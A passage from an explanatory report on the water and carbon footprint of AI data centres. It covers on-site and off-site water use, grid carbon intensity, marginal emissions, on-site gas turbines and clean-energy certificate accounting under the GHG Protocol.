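Li and colleagues also estimate the water needed to answer a request, assuming that a prompt of up to 800 words and a reply of 150 to 300 words use 0.004 kWh of server electricity. At the US average, this comes to 17 millilitres, including 2 used on site. The total ranges from 7 millilitres in Ireland to 48 in Washington. This estimate is the source of the popular claim that GPT-3 consumes a 500-millilitre bottle of water for every 10 to 50 responses. Most of that water evaporates at power plants. They think the electricity figure is probably too low for GPT-3, and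 it is a poor guide to the models people use today.

### Multiplying WUE by PUE

Estimates of this kind sometimes multiply the on-site water by PUE as well, which counts the overhead twice. The correct figure for Arizona is:

1,287,000 kWh × 1.63 L/kWh = 2.10 million litres

Multiplying by the PUE of 1.18 gives 2.48 million, which overstates the on-site water by 18%. The percentage error equals the site's overhead, so it would be 32% in Indonesia. There is no error in India, where the WUE is zero.

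The total changes less, because most of the water is used off site. Arizona's total would rise by 4%. Leaving PUE out of the off-site calculation is a more serious error for Arizona, because it would cut the off-site figure from 7.53 million litres to 6.38 million and the total by 12%.

### On-site and off-site totals for the United States

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that US data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons (66 billion litres) of water on site in 2023. The power plants that supplied them consumed about 211 billion gallons (nearly 800 billion litres), about twelve times as much.

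Other studies give lower ratios. Cooley and Shimabuku found ratios from 2.4 to 12. The Berkeley ratio is at the top partly because it includes reservoir evaporation and assumes a low average WUE. Using ITIF's figure for thermal plants and leaving out reservoirs would cut the off-site total to about 67 billion gallons. Han and colleagues' company data suggest that on-site consumption is about a third higher than the Berkeley estimate. With both changes, the ratio would be about three, so power plants would still consume most of the water.

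The Berkeley estimate assumes that every data centre uses the average electricity mix of its local grid. It leaves out contracts for wind and solar power and generators on the data centre's own land. ITIF argues that including them would lower the total, since wind and solar need little water. This argument is reasonable for a solar farm that a company paid to build, but much less reasonable for a certificate from a farm that would have run anyway.

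Smith and colleagues updated the laboratory's electricity estimates in 2026 but not its water estimates. If the off-site factor stayed at 4.52 litres per kWh, generating the 649 TWh they project for 2030 would consume about 2.9 trillion litres of water at power plants, 3.7 times the 2023 figure.

### Should data centres answer for off-site water?

Li and colleagues argue that companies should report the water consumed at the power plants that supply them, just as they already report those plants' carbon emissions. Both result from the same electricity purchases. Leaving the water out would also reward operators for moving consumption from their own cooling towers to power plants. Some companies already publish the figure, including Meta, which reported 55 billion litres of off-site consumption for 2023, or 3.7 litres per kWh.

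Han and colleagues leave off-site water out of their study of public water systems because most of it is not of drinking quality and doesn't come from the local utility. A figure that includes evaporation at a dam 300 kilometres away would do little to help a town decide whether it can supply a new data centre. Han and colleagues still want companies to measure off-site withdrawal and consumption, because both affect regional rivers.

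A data centre's water footprint can reasonably include water evaporated at power plants, even though power companies choose how to cool those plants and a factory using the same electricity would cause the same evaporation. Both points apply equally to carbon, and companies still report the emissions from the electricity they use. A data centre operator can also choose a different grid, which many factories can't easily do.

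Reservoir evaporation is harder to attribute to a data centre than a gas plant's water use. A gas plant evaporates more water when it generates more electricity, but a lake behind a dam evaporates about the same amount whether or not a data centre uses the power. Suppose switching the Washington site in the GPT-3 table to dry cooling eliminated its WUE of 0.95 but raised its PUE by 0.10. At the average off-site factor of 9.5, the extra electricity would consume 0.95 litres per kWh of server electricity, cancelling the saving. If a gas plant supplied the extra electricity, it would consume only about 0.05 litres, and the switch would save nearly all of the 0.95 litres.

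A data centre's water footprint should include the off-site water used to generate its electricity, but with reservoir evaporation listed separately. Including that evaporation is fair when dividing the water used for a region's electricity among its consumers. It gives the wrong answer when an operator wants to know how water use will change if the site uses more or less power.

### Water stress and scarcity weighting

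A litre matters more where water is short. Water stress is the share of a region's available water that people already use or claim. Cooley and Shimabuku report that nearly a third of US data centres are in areas of high or extremely high water stress, and that the share is two-thirds among those that companies have built or started developing since 2022.

Power plants can be in water-stressed areas too. ESG Dive describes an August 2026 report by Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors, on seven states with around half of the country's data centres. Power plants that draw on areas of medium-high to extremely high water stress generate 66% of those states' electricity. Ceres's water director, Kirsten James, says in Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* that people don't usually associate some of these states with shortages, and that hardly any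 data centre developers or power companies report on the risk.

Scarcity weighting tries to put this into the calculation. The best-known method, AWARE, gives each area a factor between 0.1 and 100 that rises as water becomes scarcer. Multiplying litres by the factor gives a weighted total in which a litre from a dry area counts for more. Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues (2025), in *ThirstyFLOPS*, point out that the data centre and its power plants need separate factors, since they may be in quite different places:

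Weighted water = server electricity × (WUE × scarcity at the site + PUE × off-site water factor × scarcity at the power plants)

The reference job at the hypothetical site in the first section consumes 0.5 million litres of water on site and 3.6 million at power plants. If the site's scarcity factor is 20 and the power plants' is 1, multiplying by these factors gives weighted amounts of 10 million and 3.6 million. On-site water makes up 12% of the actual litres but 74% of the weighted total. If the factors were reversed, it would make up less than 1% of the weighted total.

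Weighting water use by local scarcity can change which site looks best. Jiang and colleagues compared four supercomputers in Italy, Japan, Illinois and Tennessee. Polaris, near Chicago, consumed the least water per kWh but had the highest weighted figure, because water in that area counts as scarce under their method.

The accuracy of the results depends on the scarcity data. Jiang and colleagues found large differences between counties in the same state, so a regional average can be badly wrong for one site. They had no comparable detail outside the United States. A data centre may also draw power from many plants, each with its own factor. Weighted litres are useful for comparing sites, but they don't correspond to any real volume, so a utility can't use them to plan its supply.

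### Peak demand on local utilities

Annual totals and scarcity weighting do not show the summer peaks that local utilities must plan for. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* compares water users by their peaking factor, which is their highest daily use divided by their average daily use. This factor is 1.5 to 2.5 for typical customers and 3 to more than 30 for data centres.

Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts of servers generally requires a peak water capacity of 1.9 to 9.5 million litres a day. In the most recent national survey, from 2006, US water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had average spare treatment capacity of about 3.2 million litres a day, and those serving more than half a million had about 36 million. A small town could struggle to supply a 100-megawatt site, and a gigawatt site could exhaust a large city's spare capacity.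 Han and colleagues think spare capacity is probably no greater today.

Utilities can expand their water supply, but only slowly. The Indiana data centre that secured 30 million litres a day may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, because the water project it depends on will take about six years and cost more than $1 billion. In Virginia, according to county records, increasing one data centre's supply from 7.6 to 30 million litres a day would limit the water available for other development nearby.

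Han and colleagues project that data centres across the country will need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if their water use per kWh stays at the 2024 level. For comparison, New York City uses about 3.8 billion litres on an average day. Cutting water use per kWh by 10% every year would reduce the requirement to between 0.9 and 2.3 billion litres a day. Without those cuts, Han and colleagues value the new capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion, which is small compared with the industry's spending on data centres but large for the utilities. Developers sometimes pay for the work, and one company has committed up to $400 million for water infrastructure around its Louisiana sites. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* warns that in other cases residents may pay through their water bills.

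### Is AI's water use negligible?

ITIF puts the water consumption of US data centres, including the power plants that supply them, at less than 1% of the national total, and concludes that there is no "universal national water problem". The percentage is sound. If anything, it overstates AI's share, since it covers all data centres and includes reservoir evaporation. Even if consumption grew in line with the electricity projection for 2030 and nothing else changed, the share would stay below 4%.

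Data centres' share of water use is larger when measured against public water supplies, which don't serve most farms and power plants. Han and colleagues project that in 2030 data centres' on-site use could account for 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw and 4% to 7% of what their users consume. The second range is higher because data centres evaporate most of their water, while other customers return most of theirs.

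National shares of water use are not enough to judge local impact, because water is harder to move than electricity and utilities can rarely bring it long distances. Plentiful water in Pennsylvania doesn't help Phoenix. ITIF notes that some areas near Phoenix now limit all development because no more drinking water is available, and Ceres estimates that data centre growth could increase water stress in Phoenix by as much as 32%.

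Among the 65 large data centres that Cooley and Shimabuku studied, the median withdrew about 460,000 litres of water a day, roughly what 400 US households use at home. A city can usually supply that without difficulty. The largest withdrew almost 15 million litres a day, as much as about 13,000 households. Concern about local supplies is justified for sites that large, and for smaller ones that rely on evaporative cooling in dry areas or small towns. There is much less reason for concern about dry-cooled sites, because most of the water they consume is used at power plants.

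## Power source mix and carbon intensity

The two site factors that determine a job's carbon emissions are PUE and the grid's carbon intensity. PUE rarely differs by more than a factor of two between data centres, but carbon intensity can differ by a factor of 50 or more between grids. Moving a job to a cleaner grid therefore usually cuts its emissions by far more than moving it to a more efficient data centre.

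### Adding up a grid's carbon intensity

Coal, gas and oil plants emit carbon dioxide as they burn fuel. Nuclear plants, dams, wind turbines and solar panels emit almost none while they run, though building them and supplying their fuel causes some emissions. As with water, operational values cover only generation, while life-cycle values also cover fuel supply and construction. For European grids, Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues use these values, in grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh:

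| Source | Operational | Full life cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 760 | 936 |
| Oil | 600 | 778 |
| Gas | 370 | 434 |
| Biomass | 1,030 | 230 |
| Solar | 0 | 37 |
| Onshore wind | 0 | 12 |
| Hydropower | 0 | 11 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 5 |

Like the off-site water factor, a grid's carbon intensity is an average weighted by each source's share of the supply. On the hypothetical grid in the previous section, only gas (40% of the supply) and coal (15%) contribute to the operational figure:

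(0.40 × 370) + (0.15 × 760) = 262 g/kWh

With life-cycle values, the mix's carbon intensity is 318 g/kWh. Coal supplies 15% of the electricity but causes 44% of the emissions. Replacing the coal with wind would therefore cut carbon far more than replacing the hydropower, although replacing the hydropower would cut water use more.

Individual plants can differ a lot from these averages. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, used measured emissions from about 700 fossil-fuel units run by suppliers to PJM, the largest US grid operator, whose area includes most of Virginia. The median coal unit emitted 900 g/kWh, so the European value would understate its emissions by 16%. The median was 380 g/kWh for combined-cycle gas plants, which use their exhaust heat to generate more electricity, and 570 g/kWh for simple gas turbines, which do not.

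### Contrasting grids

Published averages for grid carbon intensity come from different years and methods, so small differences between them mean little. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives a value for France, and *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists averages for the grids serving several of Google's data centres. The Swedish and Indian figures below are estimated from the life-cycle values above. Northernmost Sweden generates nearly all its electricity from reservoir hydropower and wind, while India gets roughly three-quarters from coal.

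| Grid | g CO2e/kWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Northernmost Sweden | about 11 | Estimate from the 2024 mix |
| France | 57 | Value used for BLOOM |
| North Carolina | 201 | April 2020 |
| PJM, including most of Virginia | 270–360 | Monthly averages, 2025 |
| Texas | 332 | Supply to the Olmo 3 cluster |
| Iowa | 478 | 2020 |
| Taiwan | 545 | September 2019 |
| India | about 700 | Estimate from the coal share |

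The reference job, with 1 GWh of server electricity and a PUE of 1.2, would emit about 13 tonnes in northernmost Sweden, 68 in France, 398 in Texas and 840 in India.

Carbon intensity also changes through the year. Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues found that in 2024 it ranged from 8 to 67 g/kWh in France, from 33 to 241 in Spain and from 226 to 682 in Poland. Wind and sunshine caused much of the variation. Poland's lowest figure was still more than three times France's highest, so the choice between those two countries matters more than the choice of hour.

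### Operational or life-cycle values

On a grid that runs mainly on fossil fuels, switching from operational to life-cycle values raises carbon intensity by about a fifth, and the ranking of sites rarely changes. The relative increase is much larger on a very clean grid. Northernmost Sweden's carbon intensity is close to zero with operational values and about 11 with life-cycle values. Solar and nuclear power both have an operational value of zero, but solar's life-cycle value is about seven times that of nuclear.

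Biomass is the only source in the table whose life-cycle value is lower than its operational value. Burning wood releases a lot of carbon dioxide, but life-cycle studies subtract the carbon that the trees absorbed as they grew. If a grid gets 20% of its electricity from biomass, that biomass adds 206 g/kWh to the grid's average carbon intensity on an operational basis, but only 46 g/kWh on a life-cycle basis. A comparison between sites therefore needs to use the same type of value throughout. In company accounts, operational emissions from purchased electricity belong in scope 2 and the rest of the life-cycle emissions in scope 3.

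### Imports and grid losses

Imports change a grid's carbon intensity as well as its water factor. In 2024 Slovakia, which generates mostly nuclear power, imported electricity equal to 46% of its own generation and exported about as much. The imports were more carbon-intensive, so the electricity used in Slovakia had a higher carbon intensity than the electricity generated there. In Germany, the electricity used usually had the lower carbon intensity because much of the imported electricity came from France and Switzerland. France imported so little that the two intensities were almost equal.

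To calculate these effects, Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues trace electricity flows between countries at 15-minute intervals. They assume that a country's exports have the same mix as the electricity that stays there.

Power lines also lose some electricity as heat before it reaches the data centre. PUE doesn't include this loss because it happens before the site's meter. If the network loses 5%, plants must generate 1.05 kWh for each kWh delivered, and a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh at the plant becomes 421 g/kWh at the meter. Some published carbon intensity figures already include these losses, so adding the losses again would overstate emissions.

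### BLOOM, OPT and GPT-3

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters that an international group trained in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Meta's OPT is almost the same size. Luccioni and colleagues report that training OPT used 25% less electricity than training BLOOM (324 MWh compared with 433 MWh) but produced nearly three times the carbon emissions (70 tonnes compared with 25 tonnes). OPT's emissions were higher because its electricity had a carbon intensity of 231 g/kWh, compared with 57 g/kWh for BLOOM's.

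*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its next family of models, removes the effect of location by applying the US average of 385 g/kWh to every model. It also uses its own, slightly higher estimates of electricity use, which include overhead. With these figures, training OPT would emit about 137 tonnes and training BLOOM about 183. This method compares the models' efficiency better, but it doesn't give the actual emissions from training.

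Luccioni and colleagues also compare BLOOM with GPT-3, which emitted about 20 times as much. It's tempting to credit the French grid with the whole difference, but GPT-3 also used more electricity:

| | GPT-3 | BLOOM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, without building overhead | 1,170 MWh | 433 MWh | 2.7 |
| Carbon intensity | 429 g/kWh | 57 g/kWh | 7.5 |
| Emissions | 502 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 20 |

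BLOOM would have emitted 186 tonnes on GPT-3's assumed grid, while GPT-3 would have emitted 67 tonnes on BLOOM's. The grid is the larger factor, but GPT-3 would still have emitted well over twice as much as BLOOM if both had run in the same place. GPT-3 ran on an older generation of NVIDIA chips, which probably explains much of the difference in electricity use.

Many comparisons use GPT-3's published 1,287 MWh and put the electricity ratio at three. That figure already includes data centre overhead, because Patterson and colleagues calculated it by multiplying 10,000 chips by 330 watts each, 14.8 days and a PUE of 1.10. The water totals for GPT-3 in the previous section are therefore about 10% too high.

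The ratio of 2.7 is uncertain because the BLOOM figure is GPU-hours multiplied by the chips' rated power. It leaves out processors, memory and fans, which the GPT-3 figure includes. Luccioni and colleagues also measured the cluster's power draw during training, which was about 200 kW including cooling. Over the 118 days of training, the cluster therefore used about 567 MWh. GPT-3's 1,287 MWh is 2.3 times that.

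The carbon intensity ratio of 7.5 is uncertain because Patterson and colleagues used the US average for GPT-3, as where GPT-3 was trained is not public. On a grid like North Carolina's in 2020, the ratio would have been 3.5.

Guessing where a model was trained can cause large errors in estimates of its emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Machine Learning Training Keep Rising Evidencing Rebound Effect* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimated emissions for many models by assuming that each ran on the electricity mix of its developers' country. This assumption fails when developers train a model abroad. For example, applying the US average of 429 g/kWh to a model that a US company trained in France would overstate its emissions more than sevenfold.

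The grid still affects emissions with current hardware. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that pretraining Lucie, a newer model trained on Jean Zay, took 574,564 H100 GPU-hours and emitted 21.1 tonnes including manufacturing, or 37 grams per GPU-hour. Base training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in Texas, also on H100s, emitted about 450 grams per GPU-hour without counting manufacturing. The Texas GPUs may have run at a higher load, but the grid accounts for most of a gap that large.

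### The same jobs in sixteen cloud regions

The comparison between BLOOM and GPT-3 involves different models and chips. Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, isolated the effect of location by taking the measured electricity use of eleven training jobs and calculating the resulting emissions in sixteen regions of Microsoft's cloud (nine in North America, six in Europe and one in Australia). They used estimates, for five-minute intervals in 2020, of the emissions that extra demand causes on each grid.

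One of the jobs, pretraining the small language model BERT, used 37.3 kWh over 36 hours. It would have emitted about 7 kg in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. In the largest job, the team trained a model with 6.1 billion parameters for only 13% of a full run. A full run would have emitted 21 to 78 tonnes, depending on the region. These totals are too low because the team measured only the GPUs' electricity, but this hardly affects the ratio between regions.

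Dodge and colleagues then kept each job in one region and changed when it ran. They tested delaying the start by up to 24 hours, and pausing the job whenever the grid was dirty. These are the average savings for three of the jobs:

| Job and normal duration | Delayed start | Pauses adding up to 24 hours | Pauses doubling the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, under half an hour | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
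| BERT, 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| 6.1-billion-parameter model, 8 days | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

A short job can run during the cleanest part of the day, but a long one runs through many days and nights whenever it starts, so delaying it by a day barely reduces its emissions. Pausing a long job reduces them more, by up to about 25% in the region with the most variable grid.

These savings are upper limits, since the method chooses the best times with perfect knowledge of future emissions. It also assumes that a paused job uses no electricity. The H100 server at Brookhaven drew 1.86 kW when idle and 7.92 kW while training a language model. If pauses doubled the length of a run and such a server idled through them, its electricity use would rise by 23%, more than cancelling the average saving of 11%. The operator could give the chips other work during the pauses, but that work would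 then run in high-carbon hours. For large training runs, choosing a cleaner region cuts emissions much more than choosing cleaner hours.

### What an extra megawatt causes now

Average carbon intensity divides a grid's total emissions among all its users, so it doesn't show how much emissions change when one user needs more power. Marginal carbon intensity measures that change, which depends on which plants increase their output.

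Grid operators generally use the cheapest available plants first. Wind, solar and nuclear plants have low running costs, so they usually produce whatever they can regardless of small changes in demand. When a data centre starts a job, a gas or coal plant typically has to generate more.

Shi and Yan model the PJM grid's fossil-fuel plants for one hour, at 9 a.m. on 20 January 2025. The next plant available to meet extra demand was a coal unit that emitted 960 g/kWh and had 47.5 MW of spare capacity. A data centre that needed another 100 MW would use all of that capacity, and a gas plant emitting 400 g/kWh would supply the remaining 52.5 MW. Emissions from the added power would average roughly 660 g/kWh. For a much smaller increase, such as the reference job's draw of 1.7 MW over a month, the coal unit could have supplied all the extra power in that hour, at 960 g/kWh.

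The grid's carbon intensity averaged 350 g/kWh over January, but each additional kWh of demand caused about 650 g of emissions. The reference job would cause 780 tonnes of emissions, but its footprint calculated from the average would be 420 tonnes. Location-based reporting would assign the remaining 360 tonnes to other users of the grid, because the job's emissions raise the average for everyone.

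The true gap is probably smaller. The model omits transmission limits, and in nearly half of all hours its next plant to supply power burns coal. PJM's signal for Ashburn, in Virginia's main data centre cluster, was in the coal range only 21% of the time that January and in the gas range 59%. Combining those shares with typical plant emissions gives a marginal figure of around 500 g/kWh, still over 40% above the average.

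Average and marginal figures can differ even more on a clean grid. France exported 18% of its generation in 2024, and a new French data centre may use electricity that would otherwise have gone abroad. If gas plants in neighbouring countries had replaced the electricity used to train BLOOM, about 520 MWh including overhead, training would have caused 192 tonnes of emissions at 370 g/kWh, compared with 30 tonnes using the French average. With the PJM figures for January 2025, the same training in Virginia would come to 182 tonnes using the average figure and 338 using the marginal one. Emissions are lower in France on both measures, but the difference shrinks from sixfold on average figures to less than twofold on marginal ones. At times when France had more nuclear or renewable power than it could sell, training there would have added almost no emissions.

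### What it causes over years

The short-run marginal figure treats the power plants as fixed. But a data centre may run for decades, and its demand can lead companies to build new plants or keep old ones open. The long-run marginal carbon intensity includes these changes. *Long-Run Marginal Emission Rates for Electricity*, from the US government laboratory NLR (formerly NREL), recommends it for estimating the impact of changes that last more than several years. In *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, Gagnon and Cole (2022) compared the long-run figure with the average and short-run marginal figures and found that it gave the best estimates of how emissions changed.

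A hypothetical data centre drawing a steady 100 MW would use 876 GWh a year. On a grid with PJM's January figures, its share of emissions at the average carbon intensity would be 307,000 tonnes a year. In the short run, existing plants would emit an extra 569,000 tonnes a year to supply it. If companies later built enough wind and solar to cover 70% of its demand, and efficient gas plants covered the rest, the extra emissions would fall to about 100,000 tonnes a year. If a coal plant stayed open to supply it instead, they would be nearly 790,000 tonnes.

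Both outcomes are plausible. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) notes that fast growth in demand can lead planners to reconsider when to close coal and gas plants. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) modelled the new data centres that companies have announced. In one constrained region, running existing coal and gas plants for more hours provided about 75% of the locally supplied energy, and the region needed another 29 TWh of imports. A calculation that covers only the region misses the emissions from those imports.

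### Which figure to use

Average carbon intensity suits accounting because all users' shares add up to the grid's actual emissions. Shares based on marginal rates don't add up this way. Shi and Yan cite an earlier test on a model grid in which assigning emissions to every user at the marginal rate gave a total more than twice what the power plants emitted. But in the same test, moving data centre work to places with a lower average rate left total emissions about the same or slightly higher, and only moving work according to marginal rates reduced them.

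The short-run marginal figure is in principle the right one for deciding when to run a flexible job, or which existing site should run it, but it's hard to estimate accurately. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) points out that the marginal figure, unlike the average, can't be measured directly and follows no regular daily pattern. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) calls it a poor metric for both accounting and grid flexibility. PJM's five-minute signal stayed in the same range from one interval to the next less than half the time, so a reading at the start of a job is a poor guide to the next hour.

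The accuracy of marginal emissions rates also depends on the size of the change in demand. When Shi and Yan applied the rate for the next plant in line to an increase of 1,000 MW, it was wrong by more than 10% in at least 60% of hours in most months of 2025. Errors partly cancel over many decisions. In *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, Cote and Sun (2025) added a 200 MW load to a model of the western US grid at 1,000 random places and times. The total increase in emissions was 14% more than the marginal rates predicted. Marginal rates are therefore more reliable for a policy that an operator applies for a year than for a single hour.

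The long-run figure is the most relevant for choosing where to build, although it depends on forecasts of what companies will construct. A single training run seldom affects construction decisions, and it may not add demand if another customer would have used the same chips.

Reviewers of a paper by Patterson and colleagues objected that running a job in a clean data centre merely pushes other work to a dirtier one. Patterson's team replied that data centres have spare capacity and can expand, and that Google trains large models on separate machines that don't compete with ordinary computing. This reply is persuasive where chips would otherwise sit idle, but weaker for an AI cluster that is fully booked. Choosing a clean site then matters mainly because it encourages the operator to build more there.

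### Gas turbines beside the data centre

Some operators generate their own electricity because the local grid can't supply enough soon enough. For example, xAI has run gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, since 2024. The carbon intensity of this electricity depends on the turbines' emissions rather than the grid average. Those emissions are scope 1 for a company that owns and runs the turbines.

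Using the median rates that Shi and Yan measured at US power plants, the reference job would emit:

| Supply | g/kWh | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| On-site combined-cycle gas plant | 380 | 456 tonnes |
| On-site simple gas turbines | 570 | 684 tonnes |
| PJM grid, average for January 2025 | 350 | 420 tonnes |
| PJM grid, extra demand in January 2025 | 650 | 780 tonnes |

A turbine's type and condition both make a large difference to its emissions rate. A tenth of the simple turbines emitted more than 830 g/kWh and a tenth emitted less than 460. Many of them run for only a few hours at a time to meet peaks in demand, which wastes fuel, so turbines that run steadily for a data centre would probably emit less per kWh than the median. These rates exclude methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

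If a site gets 60% of its electricity from simple turbines and 40% from the PJM grid, its average carbon intensity is:

(0.60 × 570) + (0.40 × 350) = 482 g/kWh

Using the grid average for the whole site would understate its emissions by 27%.

Whether on-site gas increases total emissions depends on what power it replaces. Simple turbines look much worse than the grid average, but they may be about the same as the coal and gas plants that would otherwise have supplied the extra demand, and a combined-cycle plant may be better. That advantage could easily disappear if the grid adds wind and solar power, because a gas plant built for one data centre will keep emitting at about the same rate for as long as it runs. At 570 g/kWh, turbines supplying a steady 100 MW emit about 500,000 tonnes a year.

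On-site gas turbines also pollute the air nearby. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. Carbon intensity doesn't measure these pollutants. Two turbines with the same carbon emissions can release very different amounts of them, depending on their burners and whether a catalyst cleans the exhaust. A gas-fired power station on the grid causes similar pollution, but it may be far from the data centre. People living near an on-site plant therefore need figures for its nitrogen oxides and particles as well as its carbon.

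Most data centres also have backup generators, usually diesel, which run during tests and power failures. Shi and Yan report that a transmission fault in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026 moved about 3,800 MW of data centre demand to on-site backup supplies. If oil-fired generators had carried all of it for an hour at 600 g/kWh, they would have emitted about 2,300 tonnes. That is small compared with the sites' annual emissions from normal operation, but the exhaust would have come from hundreds of generators close to the ground, many near homes.

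## Clean-energy contracts and the carbon figure a company reports

The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, the carbon accounting rules that most large companies follow, calls for two figures for emissions from electricity use. The location-based figure uses the carbon intensity of the local grid, so a data centre on a grid at 400 g/kWh reports 400 grams of emissions for each kilowatt-hour it uses. The market-based figure for the same data centre can be zero if the company has bought enough clean electricity under contract. Companies choose which figure to put in their headlines.

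For 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 15.1 million tonnes of location-based emissions from the energy it bought and 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions. Both figures appear in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*.

### Certificates, contracts and annual matching

Electricity from a wind farm mixes with all the other electricity on the grid, so nobody can trace it to a particular data centre. Certificates are used to record who can claim it. A registry issues one certificate for every megawatt-hour (MWh) that a wind or solar farm generates, and the farm's owner can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately. To claim the clean power, a company buys the certificate and cancels it in the registry so that nobody else can use it. The company can then count one MWh of its own consumption as zero-emission.

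Large technology companies get most of their certificates through power purchase agreements (PPAs), which are long-term contracts to buy a plant's output at an agreed price. In a physical PPA, the buyer takes the electricity. In a virtual PPA, the plant's owner sells the electricity on the local market, and the two parties settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. If the agreed price is $40 per MWh and the market price is $30, the buyer pays the owner $10 per MWh. If the market price is $55, the owner pays the buyer $15. The owner earns $40 either way, and the buyer usually receives the certificates. PPAs of both types make up 90% of the Google clean-energy contracts tracked in S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026).

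At the end of the year, the company compares its certificates with its electricity use:

Market-based emissions = (electricity used − electricity covered by certificates) × carbon intensity of the remaining supply

If the certificates cover all the electricity used, the company has a 100% annual match.

Market-based accounts can undercount emissions when customers without clean-energy certificates use the grid average instead of the carbon intensity of the remaining supply. Suppose a grid supplies 1,000 GWh a year, of which 400 GWh comes from wind and 600 GWh from gas plants that emit 370 g/kWh. The plants emit 222,000 tonnes, so the grid average is 222 g/kWh. One company uses 400 GWh, buys all the wind certificates and reports zero emissions. If the other customers apply the grid average to their 600 GWh, they report 133,200 tonnes, and 40% of the grid's emissions are missing from the market-based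 accounts.

The solution is for the other customers to use the residual mix, which is the supply left after removing the electricity already claimed. In this example it is all gas, at 370 g/kWh, and the accounts add up again. But comprehensive residual-mix figures exist only for Europe, and Alphabet acknowledges that double counting may occur elsewhere.

### Solar power by day, fossil power by night

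The reference job uses 1.2 GWh of facility electricity over a month, spread evenly over day and night. Suppose the operator has a contract for exactly as much solar electricity over the year as the site uses. If we ignore the seasons, the job's share of the solar electricity is also 1.2 GWh, all generated in ten daylight hours a day.

| Time of day | Used by the job | Contracted solar | Use covered in the same hour | Use not covered |
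|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 daylight hours | 0.5 GWh | 1.2 GWh | 0.5 GWh | 0 |
| 14 other hours | 0.7 GWh | 0 | 0 | 0.7 GWh |
| Total | 1.2 GWh | 1.2 GWh | 0.5 GWh (42%) | 0.7 GWh (58%) |

The annual match is 100%, but after dark the site runs on whatever the grid supplies. If the grid averages 330 g/kWh in daylight and 450 g/kWh at other times, its overall average is 400 g/kWh, and the job has three possible carbon figures:

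| Method | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Location-based | 480 tonnes |
| Market-based, annual matching | 0 |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 315 tonnes |

Annual matching also lets companies match certificates to electricity used in a different season. OneStop ESG points out that a company can use certificates from June to report zero emissions for electricity it used in December.

### Hourly matching and deliverability

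With hourly matching, a certificate counts only towards electricity used in the hour when the plant generated it. The share of consumption covered is:

Hourly match = sum over all hours of the smaller of (electricity used, clean electricity contracted) ÷ total electricity used

In hourly matching, surplus power at noon doesn't offset a shortfall at midnight. If the operator in the example doubled its solar contract, its annual match would rise to 200% but its hourly match would stay at 42%. To raise the hourly match, the operator would have to buy wind, geothermal or nuclear power, or store some of the solar power in batteries.

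Hourly matching needs certificates that record the hour in which the electricity was generated. Google began using these "granular certificates" in 2025, according to Trellis. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how the company is expanding their use.

A separate requirement, deliverability, is that the clean power could plausibly reach the site. A data centre in Virginia can currently use certificates from a wind farm in Texas, even though the Texas grid is largely separate. Proposed changes to the GHG Protocol would require the generator to be on a grid with an electrical link to the buyer's. Linklaters' *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting* lists possible evidence for purchases from a neighbouring grid, such as transmission capacity between the two grids or a contract showing physical delivery. It also warns that certificates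 could become scarce overnight, when less renewable power is available.

### The revision of the GHG Protocol

The proposals would make both requirements part of the market-based method, in the first major revision of the rules for purchased electricity in over a decade. A working group of around 45 experts spent two years drafting them, and an independent board approved them for consultation in July 2025, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). To make hourly matching easier, the GHG Protocol proposed exempting smaller organisations, phasing in the rules over several years and making allowances for existing contracts. Companies could also estimate their hourly use from load profiles (standard patterns of consumption).

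The consultation closed in January 2026, and the response was largely negative. Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Companies in North America and East Asia were especially opposed, while non-profits and academics were about evenly split. Opponents worried that the requirement would discourage companies from buying clean energy and be hard to administer and audit. Many wanted it to be optional.

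These percentages cover only the people who chose to respond, and businesses had an interest in the outcome because many would have to report higher emissions. The practical objections are still reasonable for a company with hundreds of small offices, but they are much weaker for data centre operators, which have few sites, meter their electricity closely and employ specialists to buy it.

Some support comes from companies that already want to buy power this way. In June 2026 the Climate Group, a non-profit that works with businesses, launched a coalition to promote round-the-clock carbon-free electricity (BusinessGreen, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*, 2026).

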